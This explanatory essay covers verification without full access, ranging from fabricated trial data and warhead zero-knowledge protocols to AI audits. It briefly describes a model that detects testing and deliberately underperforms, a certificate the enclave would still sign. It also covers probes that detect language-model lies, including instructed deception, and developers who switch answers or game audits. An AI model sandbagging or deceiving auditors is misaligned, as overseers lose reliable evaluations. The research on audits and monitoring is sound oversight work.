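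The gap between 44 and 2 per cent exaggerates what the spreadsheets revealed, because until early 2019 the journal asked for patient data only when something looked suspicious, such as implausible results or an author with a record of false data. It obtained 16 spreadsheets this way, and half of them contained false data.

From 2019, the journal asked for data with every trial from Egypt, mainland China, India, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. Carlisle says these countries submitted the most manuscripts. But France, Germany and the United States each submitted more trials than Iran or Turkey, so the choice may also have reflected where the editors expected problems, unless the journal was counting other kinds of manuscript as well. *Risk of bias and problematic trials* (Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall, 2024) reports that the journal also requested data for trials it had provisionally accepted.

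A fairer comparison is between all submissions from one country before and after the change. Before March 2019, Carlisle saw spreadsheets for 8 of 47 Chinese trials and found false data in 4 of the 47, or 9 per cent. Afterwards, he saw spreadsheets for 48 of 49 and found false data in 23, or 47 per cent. Most false data had probably gone unnoticed before the change, since Chinese researchers are unlikely to have become five times as prone to submitting it just as the journal began asking for spreadsheets. Across all countries, the share of trials with detected false data rose from 4 to 29 per cent.

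Even so, 44 per cent is not a reliable estimate of the rate of false data in medical trials generally. One man made the judgements, and he acknowledges that knowing where each trial came from may have influenced him. He also missed problems. One trial went through five revisions before the journal published it in March 2019. When its spreadsheet arrived that month, he spent more than 24 hours on the 536 rows and found copied blocks by sorting them by age, height and weight.

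Easier checks could not replace inspecting the spreadsheets. Carlisle had long used a statistical test that looks for implausible averages in a trial's summary figures, but 61 of the 73 trials with false data passed it at the threshold he used. Bramley and colleagues examined 209 of the later trials for other warning signs. Of the 35 fatally flawed trials, 33 were in a public registry, about the same proportion as for the rest. The flawed trials had somewhat fewer authors. They all came from single centres, but so did nearly all the other trials.

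All 35 flawed trials had patient data available, partly because the way the journal looked for flaws gave a trial without a spreadsheet little chance of being listed as flawed. The figure is therefore weaker support for requesting patient data than it appears. Bramley and colleagues also relied on Carlisle's classifications without rechecking them, so their study doesn't independently confirm those classifications.

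Requesting data seems to have some effect in itself. Bramley (2025), in *Ask, and it shall be given you*, followed 68 trials for which the journal requested patient data in 2023 and 2024. The authors sent data for 59 of them. For six, they reported errors in their own manuscripts after receiving the request, without other prompting. One group withdrew its paper without sending any data. The study had no comparison group, so some authors might have found their errors anyway, and the group that withdrew may have had another reason. But it would make sense for people to check their work when they expect someone else to.

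### Surgisphere's refusal

In the spring of 2020, a refusal to allow inspection overturned two prominent studies. On 22 May, the *Lancet* published an analysis that, according to The Rheumatologist, covered 96,000 hospital patients with Covid-19. It suggested that the drugs hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine did not help patients and might harm them. As a result, the World Health Organization paused trials of hydroxychloroquine, according to SPS's *Authors retract Lancet study indicating hydroxychloroquine was linked with higher death rates*.

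The data came from Surgisphere, a healthcare analytics company whose founder, Sapan Desai, was one of the study's four authors. More than 100 clinicians and scientists signed an open letter calling for independent validation (CIDRAP, *Authors retract controversial hydroxychloroquine study*). The other three authors then commissioned outside reviewers to establish where the data came from and whether the database was complete, and to try to reproduce the results (Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel, 2020, *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19*).

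Surgisphere would not transfer the full dataset, its client contracts, or the full report of an audit against international standards, saying that this would breach client agreements and confidentiality requirements. The reviewers withdrew, and the three authors asked the *Lancet* to retract the paper about two weeks after it appeared. The *New England Journal of Medicine* had published a study of blood-pressure drugs based on Surgisphere data, and *The BMJ* reports that that study's authors also requested a retraction.

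The refusal alone does not prove that Surgisphere invented anything, since a company that holds hospital records may well have promised not to pass them on. But its stated objection was to transferring the data to the reviewers' servers. That objection did not rule out letting the reviewers read the data on Surgisphere's own computers. A few hospitals could also have confirmed, without releasing any patient records, that they had supplied data.

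The three authors wrote that they could "no longer vouch" for the data. Carlisle calls this illogical, presumably because they could not access the data and so could never have vouched for it. Readers who trusted the paper because it had four authors were relying on one man's company. An inspection before publication would have been very valuable, because doctors and the World Health Organization were then deciding whether to continue testing the drug.

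### Patient data in drug regulation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives patient-level data in a standard electronic format with applications for new drugs, and its statisticians can rerun the company's analyses. In the European Union, where the European Medicines Agency (EMA) coordinates the assessment of medicines, companies submit summaries or PDF listings of individual patients, according to EMA's *Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation*.

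A PDF listing may be hard to inspect even if it contains every value. Carlisle found copied blocks in a spreadsheet by re-sorting it, which he could not have done with pages of printed figures. European regulators can already request the electronic data, but someone has to think to request it.

In July 2022, EMA launched a pilot in which companies volunteer their electronic data. EMA's *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation*, an interim report, covers the five applications that had joined by December 2023. Of the participants who answered a survey, 83 per cent saw some added value for assessing medicines, such as fewer questions to send to the company, and 93 per cent saw some added value for choosing which trial sites to visit. These figures reflect participants' opinions and do not show that the data reversed any decision about a medicine.

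Participants thought statistical analysis was most valuable for complex applications and for medicines whose balance of benefits and risks was disputed. This fits the tank calculation, in which inspection is worth most when the decision is close. The interim report recommends that regulators investigate which applications need extensive analysis and use simple summaries for the rest. It also found a shortage of statistical programmers and other specialists, so some agencies could receive the data but make little use of it.

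The HMA/EMA Network Data Steering Group's *NDSG workplan 2026-2028* (2026), which covers EMA and the national agencies, schedules the move from the pilot to routine submission for 2026 to 2028, alongside new EU legislation on medicines. A follow-up report on the pilot is due in the second quarter of 2027. The agencies are therefore preparing for routine submission before publishing the fuller results, although they may learn from the pilot how best to organise it.

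Early in 2026, EMA began to review Tavneos, a medicine already on the market, because of questions about the integrity of data in its main study (PharmTech (2026)). The FDA had patient-level data when it approved the drug in 2021. If the doubts prove justified, the case will show that a regulator can have such data and still miss problems in them.

### Access, data and computing power in AI audits

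Auditors of AI models face a similar choice between summaries and the underlying material, but with more levels of access in between. Because developers resist giving deeper access, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tests whether an auditor can make up for limited access with more questions or more computing power.

The researchers simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network that they trained on cases with known answers and then tested on new ones. They varied the probe's size, the number of queries it could make, and how much of the audited model it could see. At the lowest level of access, the probe saw only the model's answer. Higher levels added the raw score or word probabilities behind the answer, then the model's hidden layers (its intermediate calculations), starting with the one nearest the output. They ran each combination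 64 times. If an auditor with little access and many queries did as well as one with deep access and few queries, then access and queries could substitute for each other.

| Audit task | What helped most | Whether data or computing power could replace access |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring how differently a model treats two groups | More queries and a larger probe | Largely, since access added little |
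| Detecting that a developer has switched the model's answers | Deeper access | Not if the auditor saw only the answers |
| Detecting lies by language models | The hidden layer nearest the output | Partly, and more fully for one of the four models |

For the first task, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models that each gave a yes-or-no answer. The probe had to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. With reasonably large probes, more queries reduced the error in that estimate by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is expected, because the gap is a property of the model's answers, and an auditor can measure it by collecting enough of them.

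In the second task, an auditor asks about one case, and a dishonest developer returns the model's answer to a similar case that produces the opposite result. A bank might do this to an auditor who asks whether its model would lend to a particular applicant. Goyal and colleagues measured how often the probes rated a switched answer as more suspicious than an honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

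Probes given only the yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5, regardless of their size or the number of queries, because a "no" looks the same for every applicant. Giving probes the raw score and all the hidden layers raised the average by about 0.19. The layer nearest the input was one of the most useful, probably because it still carried traces of the case the model had actually processed.

That result does not prove that an auditor needs to see inside a model to catch a switch. The probes judged one answer at a time, and Goyal and colleagues point out that other methods might do better with the same resources. An auditor who asked the same question through an ordinary customer account might notice that the answers differed. The simulated developer was also rather careless, handing over genuine internal calculations for the wrong case. A more determined developer might forge the calculations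 too, which would be harder, but the experiment did not test this.

For the third task, the probes judged whether replies from four large language models were lies. The models had answered true-or-false questions, sometimes under instructions to deceive. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With that layer and only 100 example replies, the probes scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 they achieved with 3,000 examples and no hidden layers. With both the layer and 3,000 examples, they reached 0.98. Mistral was an exception, because more examples could make up for the lack of access to its hidden layers.

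None of the three resources made the probes reliable on unfamiliar kinds of lie. When Goyal and colleagues tested the same probes on kinds of lie absent from the training data, the average score with full access and the most examples fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind, in which a model under pressure chooses an answer it would not otherwise give, the scores for two models were no better than chance. More access or more examples sometimes made the results worse, perhaps because the probes had learned to recognise the original instructions to deceive. Larger probes helped slightly.

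The exact figures may not apply to a real audit. The first two tasks used tiny models, and the third used a ready-made collection of lies. An auditor would also need examples with known true answers, which a developer may not have. Some of the charts show the best of the 64 runs, so they overstate how well an auditor would do with one attempt.

The study still gives an auditor reason to decide what she wants to know before negotiating access. If she wants to measure whether a model treats two groups differently, she could give up access to its hidden layers in return for more queries. If she suspects the developer is replacing the model's answers, more answers obtained the same way will not help. In that case, she should insist on seeing inside the model or on a way of questioning it that the developer does not control.

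## Confirming a claim without revealing the object

An assessor may be able to arrange a mediated inspection of an object that its owner will never let her see. In a mediated inspection, a device, a protocol or a trusted party checks the object and gives her only the result. Suppose the factory refuses to show the regulator its gauge trace because the curve reveals the properties of a secret alloy. They could instead connect the tank to a box that measures the pressure for an hour, then lights a green lamp if the pressure held or a red one if it fell.

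She learns no more about the tank from the green lamp than from a letter that reads "passed". The letter is an attestation, so she has to trust the factory's word. With the lamp, she has to trust the box, which she can examine before the test more easily than she can examine someone's honesty. But she still needs to know whether the box was connected to the right tank, whether an hour is long enough to reveal a slow leak, and who checked the box. Much more elaborate methods raise the same three problems.

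### Information barriers

The most careful work on mediated inspection comes from nuclear disarmament. Past treaties between Washington and Moscow relied mostly on counting missiles and bombers, which inspectors can see. A treaty on the warheads themselves would require inspectors to confirm that an object awaiting dismantlement is a real warhead without learning its design. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) report in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* that no state has yet tried to verify warhead dismantlement with another party under an arms control agreement. The evidence therefore comes from laboratories and simulations.

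The usual proposal is an information barrier, equipment that takes a detailed radiation measurement of a warhead but shows the inspector only a green or red light. The host, who owns the warhead, must be sure that the equipment leaks nothing, while the inspector needs to know that the light reflects a genuine measurement, even though the host will probably keep the equipment between visits. If it contains modern computer chips, neither side can rule out a hidden function, because the chips have millions of components too small for X-ray imaging to show.

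Kowitt and colleagues tried to solve this by building a barrier from about 500 ordinary electronic parts, such as resistors and transistors, with no software. Someone could X-ray or cut open each part, and only 15 carry the raw signal. The device fires neutrons at an object and counts those that arrive in two short periods. Uranium-235, the kind used in weapons, absorbs many of the neutrons due in one period but few of those due in the other. The ratio of the counts was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, which contains very little uranium-235. The gap was about six times its margin of error. A uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam stops the inspector from working out how much uranium the object contains.

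The host could also ask the inspector for several copies of the equipment, then take apart all but two and use those two interchangeably. With *n* copies, Kowitt and colleagues put the chance of an undetected substitution at 2/[*n*(*n* − 1)], or 1 in 45 for ten copies. That is the chance that, if the inspector altered two copies, neither is taken apart. But a single altered copy might be enough to leak a secret, and with ten copies it would escape disassembly one time in five. The host would need far more than ten copies to make that unlikely. The method also doesn't cover the detector, cables and neutron source, which others would have to check.

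Even with a trustworthy barrier, the two sides must define what counts as a warhead. They could agree on attributes, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, but the host would then know exactly which fakes would pass. The alternative is to compare each object with a reference warhead.

### Comparing two warheads without measuring either

Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012), proposed a comparison that never records the secret measurement, so nobody has to protect it afterwards. They borrowed the idea from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In their example, a host has two bags of 31 marbles each and wants to prove that both hold the same number without revealing that number.

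1. The host prepares ten pairs of buckets. Both buckets in a pair contain the same number of marbles, a large number that he picks at random for each pair.
2. The inspector chooses nine pairs and counts them. If they all match, the tenth probably does too.
3. The host empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair, which happens to hold 412 marbles per bucket.
4. The inspector counts 443 marbles in each bucket. She knows that the bags match, but can't subtract 412 because she never learned it.

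If the second bag held only 28 marbles, she would count 443 and 440. The host could hide the difference by putting three extra marbles in one bucket beforehand, but he would have to guess which pair she would leave uncounted, and he would be right one time in ten.

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), the later article by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, applies this idea to neutrons. The neutrons pass through the warhead into tubes of gel, where some of them make tiny bubbles. Thick or dense parts of the warhead let fewer neutrons through, so the pattern of bubbles would reveal its design. Before the inspection, and without the inspector present, the host therefore preloads each tube with the bubbles that a genuine warhead would leave missing. Suppose both sides agree on a total of 1,000:

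| | Tube 1 | Tube 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bubbles the host preloads in secret | 700 | 400 |
| Bubbles a genuine warhead adds | 300 | 600 |
| Total for a genuine warhead | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Bubbles a fake adds | 450 | 600 |
| Total for the fake | 1,150 | 1,000 |

If the warhead is genuine, the inspector sees about 1,000 bubbles in every detector, which she could have predicted. Chance makes the totals vary by about 32, however the 1,000 splits between preload and warhead, so she learns nothing from the variation either.

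A dishonest host could preload the tubes to match his fake. To prevent this, the host must prepare two sets of tubes, and the inspector randomly chooses which to use with the reference warhead and which with the object under test. If a dishonest host matches one set to the fake and the other to the real warhead, he has a 50 per cent chance of escaping detection in one round and about a 3 per cent chance over five rounds.

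*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) extends the calculation to more objects. Suppose a host presents nine fakes alongside one reference, and each test misses a mismatch one time in ten. His best strategy is to prepare nine sets of tubes that match the fakes and one that matches the reference. He avoids detection if the inspector happens to pair the reference with its own set (0.10), or if she pairs it with another set and the test misses the mismatch (0.09), which gives him a 19 per cent chance overall. A second independent round would cut this to under 4 per cent.

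Philippe and colleagues also tried the comparison on arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes hidden under a hood. An arrangement identical to the reference gave a flat result, and three of the four altered arrangements were unmistakably different. The fourth, in which aluminium replaced a single steel cube, was less clear, because a matching arrangement would give a result at least as uneven about 1.3 per cent of the time. They suggest a stricter criterion or repeated tests for changes that small. They used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material, so the experiment supports the principle but doesn't show which warhead fakes the method would catch.

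In practice, the method may not keep the secret either. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories warn in their review, *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, that any result that isn't flat reveals part of the preload. If the warhead is slightly out of line, its edges show up in the tubes. If the neutron source fails to switch on, the inspector sees the entire preload and can work out the pattern. Preventing her from keeping a copy doesn't solve the problem, since arms control officials generally treat letting an inspector see data as equivalent to handing it over. Philippe and colleagues see some benefit in this, because a host who cheats risks exposing his secrets, but an honest host runs the same risk whenever someone makes a mistake.

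The comparison also doesn't show that the reference is a warhead. Marleau and colleagues point out that all the objects a host presents could match because they are all empty containers. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) suggests taking the reference from a randomly chosen missile on a surprise visit, because a country that relies on its missiles for deterrence would want real warheads on them. The argument is good but relies on the country's motives, and a country with hundreds of missiles could put fakes on a few and still have a deterrent. The reference is also needed for every later comparison, so the inspector has to be sure for years that nobody has swapped it. She therefore still depends on seals, guards and custody records, which the neutron measurements were supposed to make less important.

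### Running a hidden test on a hidden model

In an AI audit, the developer may want to protect its model from theft, and the auditor may want to hide her test questions so that the developer can't train the model to answer them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose putting the model and the questions inside a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner should be unable to read. A secure chip can sign a record of which program the enclave is running. Engineers also call this record an attestation, though the chip produces it automatically, unlike the attestations discussed so far, which came from people.

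The audit works as follows:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test, and the enclave starts a program that anyone can inspect.
2. The enclave creates a key for encrypting files, and the chip signs a record of the key and the program.
3. The developer and the auditor check the record. The developer then encrypts the model with the key, the auditor encrypts the test, and both send their files.
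4. The enclave decrypts the files, runs the test and releases a single overall result.
5. The chip signs a public record that links the result to digital fingerprints of the model and the test. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

Customers can later use the model through another enclave, which only runs models whose fingerprints match the public record. This addresses a weakness of ordinary audits, in which a developer could submit one model and sell another. It doesn't cover a model that the developer uses internally and never submits.

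Schnabl and colleagues designed the system to withstand an attacker who intercepts messages, copies the computer's memory or controls the machine on which the enclave runs. They did not try to stop an attacker from shutting the audit down. Everyone must trust the company that makes the secure hardware, which for the prototype was Amazon, but other researchers have found ways to break into enclaves from several manufacturers. Running the audit on hardware from several companies would make a false result harder to produce but theft easier, because a thief would need to break into only one of the enclaves.

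The prototype tested a small language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), on 500 questions from each of three standard tests. The enclave couldn't use the graphics chips that normally run such models, so Schnabl and colleagues compressed the model so it could run on an ordinary processor.

| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | Graphics chip, uncompressed model |
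|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens (word fragments) | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct answers on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

Schnabl and colleagues say that the audit costs 21.7 times as much as using a graphics chip, but this figure matches an ordinary processor without an enclave. By their prices, the audit costs about 48 times as much with an enclave. Most of the extra cost comes from not using a graphics chip, and they expect a version that can use one to cost perhaps five times as much as normal.

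Even the prototype might be practical for a small audit, since a test that used 200,000 tokens would cost about $12 and take 30 hours. Model size is a greater obstacle. The most capable models need many graphics chips working together, and Schnabl and colleagues say that the secure versions they considered could not yet do this. A developer could submit a compressed copy instead, and the enclave could prove that the copy came from the full model, but not that the two behave alike. The compressed model answered fewer questions correctly, so testing it for dangerous abilities might make the full model look safer than it is.

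An enclave can also run a bad test correctly, so a genuine signature doesn't mean that the result is informative. If the model detects that it is being tested and deliberately underperforms, the enclave will still certify the low score.

Some organisations have begun to use enclaves anyway. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) report that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, used them in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology. They also think current enclaves are likely to be hackable.

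### Hiding the auditor's questions

Some audits fail because the company can see what the auditor is looking for. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) cites a Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. Meta learned which words Japanese regulators used to search the library for scams, ran the same searches, and deleted the advertisements it found. The regulators then saw fewer scams than they would have found with other words.

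Godinot and colleagues propose an oblivious audit, in which the company doesn't know which of its answers the auditor reads. The two sides agree on a long list of cases, and the company commits to the model's answer for every one. The auditor then picks cases at random and collects those answers by private information retrieval. She sends an encrypted request, and the company's computer combines it with the entire list of answers, so the company can't tell which answer she requested. She can decrypt only that answer. In their timings, a request to a database of one gibibyte (about a billion bytes) took about an eighth of a second.

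Godinot and colleagues apply the method to a model that makes yes-or-no decisions about people, where the auditor wants to know whether two groups get a "yes" equally often. A company can easily cheat in an ordinary audit of this kind. With 200 people in each group, it can hide a difference of one percentage point by changing two answers. To catch such changes, the auditor includes a few cases for which she already knows the model's real answer, perhaps because she asked through an ordinary customer account. These cases, which they call canaries, work only if the company can't recognise them.

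In simulations with small models, a dishonest company tried to hide half of the difference between two groups. When the model predicted whether defendants from two racial groups would reoffend, an ordinary audit with 20 canaries caught the company 37 per cent of the time, and an oblivious one caught it 60 per cent. The method did much worse when one group was small. For a model that detected hate speech in several languages, even 50 canaries raised the chance of catching the company only from 1.5 to 2.8 per cent.

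The real improvement is probably smaller, because the simulated company changed more answers than it may have needed to. In all seven comparisons, it removed the entire difference from its answers, twice as much as it needed to hide, to be confident of passing whichever cases the auditor picked. The mathematical guarantee shows that changing this many answers is enough to pass reliably, but not that changing fewer would fail. In the reoffending example, the company changed 156 answers, but a rough calculation suggests that changing about 94 would have given it the 80 per cent chance of passing that it wanted. Twenty canaries would then have caught it 42 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than in an ordinary audit.

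Hiding the questions may help more when the company has to change the thing being checked in order to pass, as in Meta's case. If the regulators had hidden their searches among thousands of possible ones, Meta would have had to delete scam advertisements for all of them, which is close to what the regulators wanted.

An oblivious audit needs no special hardware, so nobody has to trust a chip manufacturer. But unlike an enclave, it doesn't show that the answers came from a particular model. A company could use one model to fill in the list and another to serve its customers, and only the canaries might expose this. The agreed list also has to resemble the cases the model handles in real use. Godinot and colleagues say their method works with any type of model, but they tested it only on models that give short, fixed answers. Drawing up a list of everything an AI agent might do over several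 days would be much harder.

### Agreements between countries

Countries that agreed to limit AI would also need to know that nobody was secretly breaking the rules. Baker and colleagues, in a working paper from the research organisation RAND, consider rules about the models, data and code that countries use on a large scale, meaning thousands of specialised chips running for months. A country could, for example, promise to test each new model for its ability to help build weapons, or to stop developing a model that failed. They divide the job of checking into four parts, and each has unsolved problems:

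| What the other countries must confirm | How they might check | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The country made the model in the way it declared | Repeat parts of the training on computers that both sides trust | A way to detect data and code designed to fool a partial repeat |
| The model meets the agreed rule | Run the agreed tests in an enclave or on trusted computers | Chips that rival countries can both trust |
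| Known data centres did no undeclared work | Record the traffic between chips, or measure their use of power | Suitable recording devices, and better estimates of how much power a given task needs |
| There are no secret data centres | Track chips, gather intelligence and protect whistleblowers | Any assurance that enough people would notice and speak up |

An enclave helps with only one part of verifying a treaty. A country could pass every test on the models it declared while training a dangerous one elsewhere. Smaller projects might escape all four checks. The checks also can't show that a rule is sensible, since a country could stay within a treaty's limit on computing power and still produce a dangerous model.

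Baker and colleagues outline possible solutions to every technical problem they found, but think a determined country could probably get around the devices until much more research is done. The paper had not been formally peer reviewed, and its list of missing technologies is better supported than their optimism about filling the gaps. They consider whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff simpler than the devices and closer to ready. Both have precedents, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

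### Sending a person instead

Before paying for a new device, an assessor should consider whether someone both sides trust could inspect the object and report the answer. The factory might let an outside engineer with a security clearance read the gauge trace, on condition that she tells the regulator only whether the tank passed. Britain's special advocates and the embedded evaluators at AI companies do more complicated versions of this job.

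This is likely to be cheaper for a single inspection, since nobody has to design a device or prove that it is secure. A person can also notice problems that nobody thought to test for. The engineer might see that the serial number belongs to another tank, or that the test was too short to reveal a slow leak, neither of which a box with two lamps would detect.

The main objection is that a person remembers what she sees. Baker and colleagues note that information is harder to keep confidential when humans run the tests. How much this matters depends on the secret. Nobody could memorise the billions of numbers that make up an AI model, but an evaluator could easily remember a clever training method. A few dimensions of a warhead might be enough to help another country, so arms control negotiators don't simply send a physicist to look inside.

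The intermediary could also lie, or come under pressure from the side that gave her access. Two people, one chosen by each side, could examine the object together and report separately. If they disagreed, the assessor would need another check because she wouldn't know whom to believe.

Two rival governments may never find anyone they both trust with a warhead design, so it makes sense for them to spend years developing a device to check it instead. A regulator and a company in the same country can more easily agree on a reviewer, and a court can punish her if she reveals secrets or the company if it obstructs her. They could still use an enclave for the checks she does worst, such as confirming that the model on sale is the one she tested.
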